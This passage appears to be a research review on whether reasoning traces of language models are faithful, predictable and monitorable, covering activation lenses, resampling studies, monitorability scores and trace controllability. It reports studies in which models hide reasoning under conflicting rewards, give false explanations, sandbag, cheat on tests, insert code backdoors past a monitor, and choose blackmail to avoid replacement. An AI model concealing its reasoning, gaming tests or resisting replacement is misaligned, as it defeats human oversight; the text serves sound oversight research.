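A computation can depend on stored results that don't explain how it works. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one after the first can be computed from the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that uses this method needs the earlier numbers, but a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell which method produced them. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its record would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program but mislead the reader.

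This view reconciles much of the evidence by explaining how a trace can be both useful and unfaithful. An invalid trace can still hold the one number a later step needs. The view also suggests why step-by-step grading is difficult, and Levy and colleagues cite research in which human readers failed to identify the causal relations between parts of a trace. But the Catalan example shows only that a private code is possible. Rewording traces did not reduce accuracy in the model that Lanham and colleagues tested or in Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests those models mostly used the ordinary meaning of the words.

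Editing a trace can also change what the model does. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 50 requests, such as to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an item that the models almost always included (Albert Einstein, for the list of scientists). The researchers then inserted a sentence into the trace with an instruction to leave that item out and either a plausible reason or an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. The share of responses that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

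When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation. When the inserted reason was absurd, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 17.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. When it was plausible, these rates rose to 70.9%, 35.3% and 14.2%.

The experiment shows that traces can affect a model's answers, at least for requests like these. But the inserted sentence named the outcome directly, so it worked much like an instruction. The experiment doesn't show that the steps a model writes for itself have as much influence. Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, partly because activation patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were strong during the false explanations. That correlation cannot show intent, but the false explanations do show that a model's later account of its reasons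 is a poor substitute for its trace.

### Reading the activations as text

If the text can lag behind the activations, an overseer may want to read the activations directly. The logit lens does this crudely, because it treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, first estimates what the remaining layers would do:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

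The matrix J_ℓ is the average effect that a small change at layer ℓ has on the final layer, at the same token and later ones. In October 2026, *Circuits Updates* described an improved version of the lens. Some tokens add a lot of noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar activations, calculated a separate matrix for each group, and learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

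Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the Jacobian lens to detect unfaithful traces. They took pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, used the lens to find words more associated with the faithful ones, and trained a classifier on how strongly those words registered across the layers and over the course of a trace. On five datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 with one model and 0.737 with another, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier's scores ranged from 0.884 on a hint test to 0.621 on difficult biomedical questions.

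Wang and colleagues fed finished traces, including some by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to two small open-weight models and read those models' activations. One of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, had written some of the traces, and the other had written none. The activations therefore often came from a different model from the one that wrote the trace, although the title suggests that the method reads the computation behind it. The results mainly show that a model's activations as it reads a trace contain clues about the trace's faithfulness that the same model may miss when asked for a verdict. They provide little evidence about whether the lens can detect a model leaving something out as it writes.

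Anthropic's natural language autoencoders come closer to that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its text did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

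Such checks are important because the descriptions have the same weakness as reasoning traces. The reward depends on whether the second copy can use the text, and doesn't directly require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason was concern that models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Another was the need to investigate misbehaviour, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

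## From mid-2025: how far one run of reasoning can be predicted

A trace and the activations behind it show only one of the many traces the model could have written, because sampling picks each token at random. How predictable a particular trace was depends on how uncertain those picks were and which of them affected the answer.

### Uncertainty at each token

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw is. If the possible next tokens at position t have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy is

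H_t = − Σ_j p_j log p_j

Suppose a model has written "204 − 58 =" and gives "146" a probability of 0.999 and "156" a probability of 0.001. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.008. If the model is starting a new sentence and gives "So" and "Check" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.693. If it gives "So", "Check" and "Wait" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% were above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The most predictable tokens were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The least predictable included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step.

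Reinforcement learning hardly changed which positions the model was uncertain about. In responses from a 14-billion-parameter model after training, about 87% of the most uncertain fifth of positions were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Someone with the base model could therefore have predicted most of the positions where the trained model would be uncertain, but not which token it would write there.

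These uncertainties add up over a trace. Suppose a trace about the pens has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 are even choices between two options and the rest are certain. The entropy of the wording is then 200 × 0.693 = 139, and nobody can guess the wording, because there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, equally likely traces. But if 95% of those traces end in 146 and the other 5% in 156, the entropy of the answer is only 0.20, and a forecaster who always predicts 146 will be right 95% of the time. Other features, such as the length of the trace or whether it includes a check, may be easy or hard to predict whatever these two entropies are.

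### Where runs diverge

A token can have high entropy without affecting the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's". To find the choices that matter, researchers have to follow each option to its final answer.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied how individual tokens affect the final answers of GPT-3.5, which was not a reasoning model. They took one response to each question and, at every token position, sampled 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, then recorded the answers. They call a token a forking token if replacing it leads to very different outcomes.

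In one physics question, the model had just written an equation that gives 8.9, the correct answer. The next digit had a 54% chance of being 9 and a 29% chance of being 8. The model wrote 9.8, and almost every continuation from there gave that answer. Some forks were much less obvious, such as one in a word problem where the answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

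The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a letter puzzle, 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and none on a simple coin-flipping task. Some of the smaller fluctuations were noise. With 30 continuations, the estimate for an answer with a true probability of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations for each option, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 MMLU questions. For two questions they sampled 1,000, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. The probabilities of the answers then stayed flat or drifted slowly for most of a response and changed sharply at only a few tokens.

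A limit on the length of the continuations can also create an apparent breakthrough. If a model may write only 1,024 more tokens, its success rate will jump once the remaining work fits within that limit, even if nothing important has just happened. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) checked for this by also letting two small models start from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Across 178 combinations of model and problem, only one partial trace clearly gave the model something that a fresh start could not. Continuing a long trace was still usually more efficient. In all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing succeeded more often than starting again.

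### Resampling from a sentence

Sentences often correspond to steps of reasoning, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that determine where a trace goes. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they used this procedure:

1. Cut the trace just before S and have the model write the rest 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just after S and have the model write the rest 100 times.
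3. From the first set, discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as S.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the KL divergence:

importance(S) = KL( p(answer | S replaced) || p(answer | S kept) )

Suppose a question has two likely answers, 19 and 20. With S replaced, 30% of runs end in 19 and 70% in 20. With S kept, 80% end in 19 and 20% in 20. The importance of S is 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. It would be zero if the shares were the same whether S was kept or replaced.

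The researchers applied this method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, using problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important on average than calculations. Forced answering had suggested the opposite, because under that method a calculation counts as changing the answer even when an earlier plan had made the calculation almost inevitable.

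One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the correct answer is 19. The chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion and could not give the right answer immediately.

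Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may write something similar later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They used a scenario in which a model can avoid being replaced by threatening to expose a man's affair. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence" took about one to four attempts and made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Removing statements of a plan had a larger effect. A statement about survival might help someone predict blackmail, even though it doesn't seem to cause it.

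They also found that sentences the model had produced by resampling changed its decisions much more than handwritten sentences with a similar meaning. Experiments that insert handwritten text may therefore poorly predict how a model would continue its own reasoning.

Some answers become more likely gradually over a run of reasoning, rather than depending on any one sentence. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a professor's hint had swayed the model but the model hadn't mentioned it. They copied the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 endings. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

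### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Researchers have also tried to predict from the start of a trace whether the answer will be correct. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A predictor can score well without using any information from the run itself. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly on 90 of 100 attempts and a hard one on 10 of 100. The 100 successes and 100 failures form 10,000 pairs of one success and one failure. A predictor that uses only which question is easier will rank 8,100 pairs correctly and 100 incorrectly. The other 1,800 pairs are ties, because each consists of two attempts at the same question, which the predictor can't tell apart. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (8,100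 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

This problem affects several early results. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted whether two ordinary models would answer correctly, using the models' activations before they had written anything. The predictions were right 60–76% of the time on sets where half the answers were correct, compared with 54–69% for a classifier that read only the text. But the models always wrote the most probable token, so the question alone determined the response and whether it would be correct.

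David (2025) reported in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* that success was highly predictable after only a few tokens of reasoning. Bulut rebuilt this test using public data with 256 attempts at each problem. After four tokens, a probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. A predictor that ignored the reasoning and used only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem scored 0.981. When Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, the probe scored 0.496, no better than chance.

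*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more positive result for a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe that read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles scored 0.758. On a second set of questions, a baseline that used token probabilities and simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. But given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time.

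The table gives AUROC scores for three of these predictors.

| Predictor | What it reads | Across questions | Simple baseline | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | The question only | 0.64 | 0.58 (word frequencies) | 0.50 |
| Bulut, after David | First 4 tokens | 0.85 | 0.98 (success rate of other attempts) | 0.50 |
| Kirin | First 48 tokens | 0.76 | 0.52 (token probabilities) | 0.74 (second set) |

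The first row comes from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which tested gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning effort. The probe reads the activations before the first token. These are the same for every attempt at a question, so the probe must score exactly 0.5 in the last column. At the lowest effort, the same kind of probe scored 0.78 across questions. A more flexible probe fell only from 0.79 at the lowest effort to 0.76 at the highest, so much of the information was still there, in a form that a simple probe could not use.

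Kirin's result is the best evidence here that the start of a run can reveal something about that particular run. It rests on 73 pairs of attempts, one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was also visible in the text. Bulut found a strong early signal in only three of 22 problems. In two of those three, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones, because the model had answered without reasoning when it failed.

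### Predicting length and unsafe answers

The length of a trace depends partly on the question and partly on chance. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that GSM8K traces beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those beginning with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers chose the first token themselves, so the opening affects the length and is not just a sign of a harder problem.

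After each token, the model ends the trace or continues, with a probability that depends on everything written so far. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore calculate the exact expected length without sampling traces. A forecaster can still estimate it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations at the start of a trace predicted its length mainly on regular tasks, such as deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, where the working grows in proportion to the list. In general, the activations contained little information about later steps.

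The kind of step that comes next may be easier to predict than its wording. In *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations*, Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) labelled events and longer spans of activity in traces. Adding these labels to the text improved predictions of the next outcome in 70 of 76 comparisons for one model and 74 of 76 for another.

For safety, the most useful forecast is whether a model will comply with a harmful request. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open-weight models that had become less likely to refuse after training on reasoning. In one example, the model concluded in its trace that a request was illegal, then gave harmful instructions in its answer. The researchers scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted-safe answers that were safe with the share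 of safe answers that were correctly predicted. For a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of harmful requests, guessing at the base rate scored 27, GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace scored 52, and a linear probe on the activations scored 69.

On a smaller test, seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace. The probe's advantage was less consistent in the two models trained on R1's output. For both, a text classifier scored higher than the probe on area under the precision–recall curve, another standard measure, though for one the difference was negligible (53.2 against 52.7).

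The probe's F1 score rose from about 50 before the trace began to 75–80 at its end, so much of the forecast was possible from the request alone. The study tested the probe on new requests but did not compare safe and unsafe attempts at the same request, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising which requests the model tends to refuse.

### Is there a shortcut?

No one can predict a sampled trace exactly without knowing the random numbers that the program will use. With those numbers and a copy of the model, anyone can reproduce the trace by running the model again. It is harder to tell whether anyone could work out the trace much faster than the model generates it.

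Suppose a task needs a million steps that must happen one after another, and no method can do it in far fewer. Then no forecaster can always predict the result in only a thousand steps, because the forecaster's procedure would itself be a much shorter method for doing the task. For the same reason, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must write out its steps on some problems.

The argument depends on the task needing many steps, but a long calculation may have a shortcut. For example, starting with 2 and repeatedly squaring, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. The pattern repeats every four steps, so we can tell that the thousandth result is 9 without doing a thousand squarings. If the divisor is instead the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, someone who knows the primes can skip most of the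 work, but there is no publicly known general shortcut for anyone else. For most such tasks, the claim that no shortcut exists is a conjecture.

The argument also assumes that the forecaster must be right on every input, cannot look up the answer, and has no computer fast enough to finish the full calculation sooner. It doesn't rule out a forecaster who is right most of the time. It also doesn't apply when a model keeps writing after its answer has settled, since a probe can then read the answer before the model finishes writing.

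Coarse features of a reasoning trace can be predictable even when the result is not. In the squaring task with large primes, a forecaster could know in advance that the trace will have a million lines, each containing one squaring, without being able to predict the final number. In the pens example, the answer is predictable but the wording is not. A forecaster who only needs probabilities can also sample the model many times. If 95 of 100 runs end in the same answer, the estimate of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points. This method takes a hundred runs to predict one, but it works without any theory of how the model reasons.

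### Predicting success without predicting the steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that people can predict a stronger reasoner's success without predicting its steps. A club player playing a chess grandmaster can confidently predict a loss but not the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could predict those would play just as well.

The first half of this argument fits reasoning models well. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics, scored on the most common of five answers, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Someone who predicted success on every problem would have been right more often at high effort, even though the simple probe became worse at predicting which problems the model would fail. But that forecast doesn't identify the failures or show what the correct answers are.

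The second half fits less well, because a weaker model can predict most of a stronger one's text. In the hybrid that Zhang and colleagues built from a base model and its trained version, the two models' most probable next tokens differed at only about 4% of positions. Much of the remaining unpredictability is unrelated to ability. For example, whether a sentence begins with "So" or "Check" can be as much a matter of chance in a strong model as in a weak one. Yudkowsky's point applies best to the few choices that decide the outcome, such as converting 66666 to decimal.

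A forecast of success also depends on how success is defined. In OpenAI's experiment with programming tasks, a developer could have correctly predicted that the model would learn to pass the tests without foreseeing that it would eventually cheat on nearly all of them.

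## December 2025 to June 2026: forecasts of how training changes the reasoning

If developers can predict how a training method will affect a model's reasoning across all its runs, they can change the method in response, whereas they gain little from predicting a single run. Between December 2025 and June 2026, several groups published results that support such predictions, mostly about monitorability. These predictions can be shown wrong only if there is an agreed way to measure the outcome, and before this period nearly every study had used its own measure.

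### A score for monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of 13 evaluations with 24 environments, which the company's researchers describe in full in the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each evaluation, a second model reads the trace and predicts something about the first model's behaviour. There are three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the answer.
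- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask the monitor to predict a property of the output that researchers can check reliably, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score is called g-mean²:

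g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is how often it flags cases that have the property, and its true negative rate (TNR) is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and leaves 80% of the honest work unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Multiplying the two rates stops a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. If 95% of attempts are honest, a monitor that clears every attempt is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that flags half the attempts at random scores 0.25, the highest score random flagging can achieve.

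Intervention evaluations, like hint tests, have to account for answers the model would have given anyway, so they compare runs with and without the change.

A high monitorability score doesn't require a completely faithful trace. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

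### The score during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning in two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, the monitorability of the reasoning traces changed little, and it rose in the early steps. OpenAI had reasons to expect a fall, including limits on trace length, indirect pressure from rewards on the output, and random drift. The company concluded that reinforcement learning at the current scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but that much larger runs still might. This implies that the next models trained in much the same way should score about the same.

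Some results were worse than the average. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a trace reveals that the model is trying to please the user. This agrees with evidence from hint tests that an opinion in the prompt can change an answer without any sign in the trace.

Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, and found that a small model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. One possible reason is that a larger network can do more computation in its activations for each token it writes. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model was well off the trend, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

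The next two models mostly matched the forecast. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking's average monitorability was somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking's and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Monitorability fell substantially in only two groups of evaluations, Memory and Agentic Misalignment, and the Agentic Misalignment fall came entirely from a test called Anti-Scheming. OpenAI's researchers read the Memory traces counted as false alarms, which the monitor had flagged although a separate grader had detected no effect of the planted hint on the answer. Many of these traces openly used the hint. OpenAI attributed much of both falls to mismatches of this sort and stopped using Memory and Anti-Scheming until it could improve them.

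OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored worse than the rest of the GPT-5 series on two sets of health questions and about the same on the remaining evaluations. In one of the two sets, the prompt included a patient's own diagnosis. The model often wrote that this diagnosis might be a trap and did not visibly cite it as evidence, but including it still made the model more likely to choose that diagnosis. OpenAI considers this a real loss of monitorability caused by less faithful reasoning.

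OpenAI had plausible reasons for dropping the two tests, but the forecast is easier to satisfy if the developer can remove evaluations after they show a fall. A faulty analysis can also show a fall that never happened. Late in one frontier training run, the score for detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) appeared to drop, but Guan and colleagues traced this to noise.

The score is meaningful only for questions where the intervention changes the model's behaviour. The original analysis kept every question with a positive estimated effect, but when the true effect is zero, the estimate is still positive about half the time by chance. The revised method splits the 30 samples with the intervention and the 30 without it, using 60% to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible and the other 40% to calculate the score. A chance result in the first group can no longer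 inflate the score.

With this method, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few for OpenAI to report a score. The correction removes the evidence that monitorability fell, but it doesn't show that monitorability didn't fall, since the model had largely stopped sandbagging and there was little left to detect.

### Gains that depend on the training data

Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar early rise in 2025, when outcome-based training made Claude more likely to acknowledge hints before the improvement levelled off. If this always happened, developers would get more monitorable traces just by training for accuracy. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested whether the rise depends on the training data.

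They started with two small models that already wrote long traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They trained copies of each with GRPO for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture of these, rewarding only accuracy and format. The table shows the gains in g-mean², averaged over both models on science, code and general-knowledge tests.

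| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between the two columns is probably exaggerated. The early gain ends at the highest score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain starts from that score. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which inflates the early gain and shrinks the later one. The differences between subjects are harder to explain this way.

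Training on a subject didn't reliably improve monitorability in that subject. Science training made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code and sandbagging tests. Monitorability also wasn't consistently related to how well the models performed.

Instruction-following data helped even when it came later. Xiong and colleagues trained each model on the other three subjects for 600 steps, then on instruction following for another 600. Peak scores were 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without any instruction-following data. Part of the difference may come from the extra training, since the comparison models trained for only 800 steps.

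Training on hard problems had the opposite effect from what Anthropic's researchers had expected. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 after a mixed set and 0.21 after hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model solved the hard problems too rarely to develop consistent patterns of reasoning.

Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the length limit during training.

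They also looked for causes inside the models. Versions with lower entropy, whose responses were more predictable, were usually more monitorable. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was −0.82 for the smaller model. More monitorable versions also attended more to the prompt while reasoning and answering, but attended less to the trace while answering.

That last result is a reason to be careful with the score. Most of the tests plant a hint in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention the hint more often even if its answer doesn't depend on its reasoning. To check this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and measured whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, this measure of reliance on the trace rose and fell with g-mean² on most tasks, but the relationship was less consistent for the smaller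 model.

The study supports the prediction that adding instruction-following data will raise monitorability more than adding the same amount of science training. The evidence comes from two small models, so a large model that showed no such difference would be a serious counterexample.

### Classifying rewards before training

In March 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah proposed a way to predict, before training begins, what a new kind of reward will do, which developers can't learn from the results above. They wanted to explain why models had learned to hide their reasoning in some experiments, including the one by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, but had kept it readable in others where training also put pressure on the reasoning.

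They split the reward into two terms:

R(z, a) = R_output(a) + R_trace(z)

The output term depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The trace term depends only on the reasoning text, such as a penalty from a monitor that reads it. They argue that the output term shapes the computation the model performs, while the trace term shapes only the words it writes. The developer therefore has to ask whether words that earn a high trace reward could truthfully describe the computation that earns a high output reward. The answer determines how the two terms are related:

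- They are **in conflict** if no such description is possible. For example, a model may need to cheat to pass the tests while a monitor penalises any mention of cheating. The framework predicts that monitorability will fall.
- They are **orthogonal** if some text can satisfy both. A model rewarded for writing only in capitals can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS." The framework predicts no change.
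- They are **aligned** if writing a highly rewarded trace makes the model do computation that improves its output. Rewarding logically sound steps is an example. The framework predicts that monitorability will improve.

The label depends on both the task reward and the trace reward. For example, a 100-word limit on the trace conflicts with the task of following 1,000 shuffles of five cards, because the model needs to write far more than that. The same limit is orthogonal when the task is the sum about the pens, because a complete account fits easily.

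The researchers tested the framework in two environments. In one, models inserted a backdoor into code while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, models tracked a sequence of coin flips to work out the final state. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. In the coin task, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that made it unclear what it was tracking.

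These results support the prediction of harm better than the prediction of improvement. The aligned rewards did not lower monitorability, but it was already high and had little room to rise. The researchers also found conflicting rewards much harder to optimise than the others, which they attribute to language models' strong tendency to write out what they are doing. The training in some earlier experiments may have been too weak to overcome that tendency, which could explain why they found no hiding.

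The idealised formula for optimal training suggests that orthogonal rewards can also do some damage. A trace reward multiplies the probability of each trace by exp(R_trace(z)/β), so the outcome depends on how common the rewarded feature is among candid and silent traces, not just on whether a candid trace can have it.

Suppose a model cheats, and 95% of the traces behind its cheating admit it. The developer adds a reward for short traces. Only 10% of the candid traces are short, compared with 80% of the silent ones. The rewards are orthogonal, because a short trace can easily admit to cheating. With a factor of 9 for short traces, the weights are

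- candid: 0.95 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9) = 1.71
- silent: 0.05 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2) = 0.37

The candid share falls from 95% to 82% and approaches 70% as the pressure increases. In practice, a model might learn to write shorter confessions instead, which would fit the experiments, where no damage was found.

The framework predicts the direction of training's effect but not its size. When two rewards conflict, a developer can't use it to predict how much training it will take, or what level of performance the model will reach, before the damage appears. The framework also assumes that traces start out informative and that the important computation happens in them, so it is of little use for influences that need no written reasoning, such as a professor's opinion. An output reward may also change the words in the trace, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed that it can make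 traces less informative even without a trace reward.

The central prediction would fail if a model earned high scores on both of two conflicting rewards while its traces still showed what it was doing. It would also fail if monitorability collapsed under a pair of rewards that the researchers had classified as orthogonal before training.

### Following instructions about the trace

A model that can control what its reasoning trace looks like might also make its reasoning harder to monitor, even without being rewarded for it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how often models can control their traces when asked. The test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding a certain keyword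 or adding a given word to every sentence. Controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

OpenAI tested how often 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning. Among current frontier models, this rate, called controllability, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher figure, 36.1%, for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models followed instructions about their final answers much more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

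Misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain the difference. In one task, the researchers told GPT-5.2 not to use the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. The model used it several times, noted this in its trace, and then used it four more times. When told not to mention the restriction, more capable models were also more likely to discuss it in their traces.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. Prompts found by automated search also increased control, but the gains largely disappeared with new types of instruction.

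Longer traces alone could cause some of the decline. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of following an instruction in each sentence. It will comply throughout a 100-sentence trace 37% of the time, but throughout a 500-sentence trace only 0.7%. If reinforcement learning makes traces longer, as it did for R1-Zero, controllability will fall even if the model follows the instruction just as well in each sentence.

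For this reason, OpenAI's system cards compare models at a fixed length. At 10,000 characters, OpenAI reported controllability of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For traces of 50,000 characters, it later reported 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 scores higher on the longer traces, contrary to the general trend, and moves from below GPT-5.4 to above it. Differences this small are a poor basis for ranking the models, but all the scores are close to zero.

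If the trend holds, models that undergo more reinforcement learning and reason for longer should remain unable to follow such instructions reliably. A later model that could follow them throughout long traces would refute this prediction, which extrapolates from measurements and has no theory behind it. OpenAI acknowledges it doesn't know why controllability is low or whether it will stay low as models improve. The study didn't test whether fine-tuning could raise it. This gap matters for Xiong and colleagues' advice, because training on instructions might make traces more monitorable while also teaching models to control them.

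Obeying a request about lowercase letters is also different from hiding a plan. OpenAI describes its tasks as a stand-in for a better test of whether models that pursue harmful goals of their own can disguise their reasoning. In October 2026, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models depended on which control task and which monitoring evaluation the researchers compared.

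### How much a model can do without a trace

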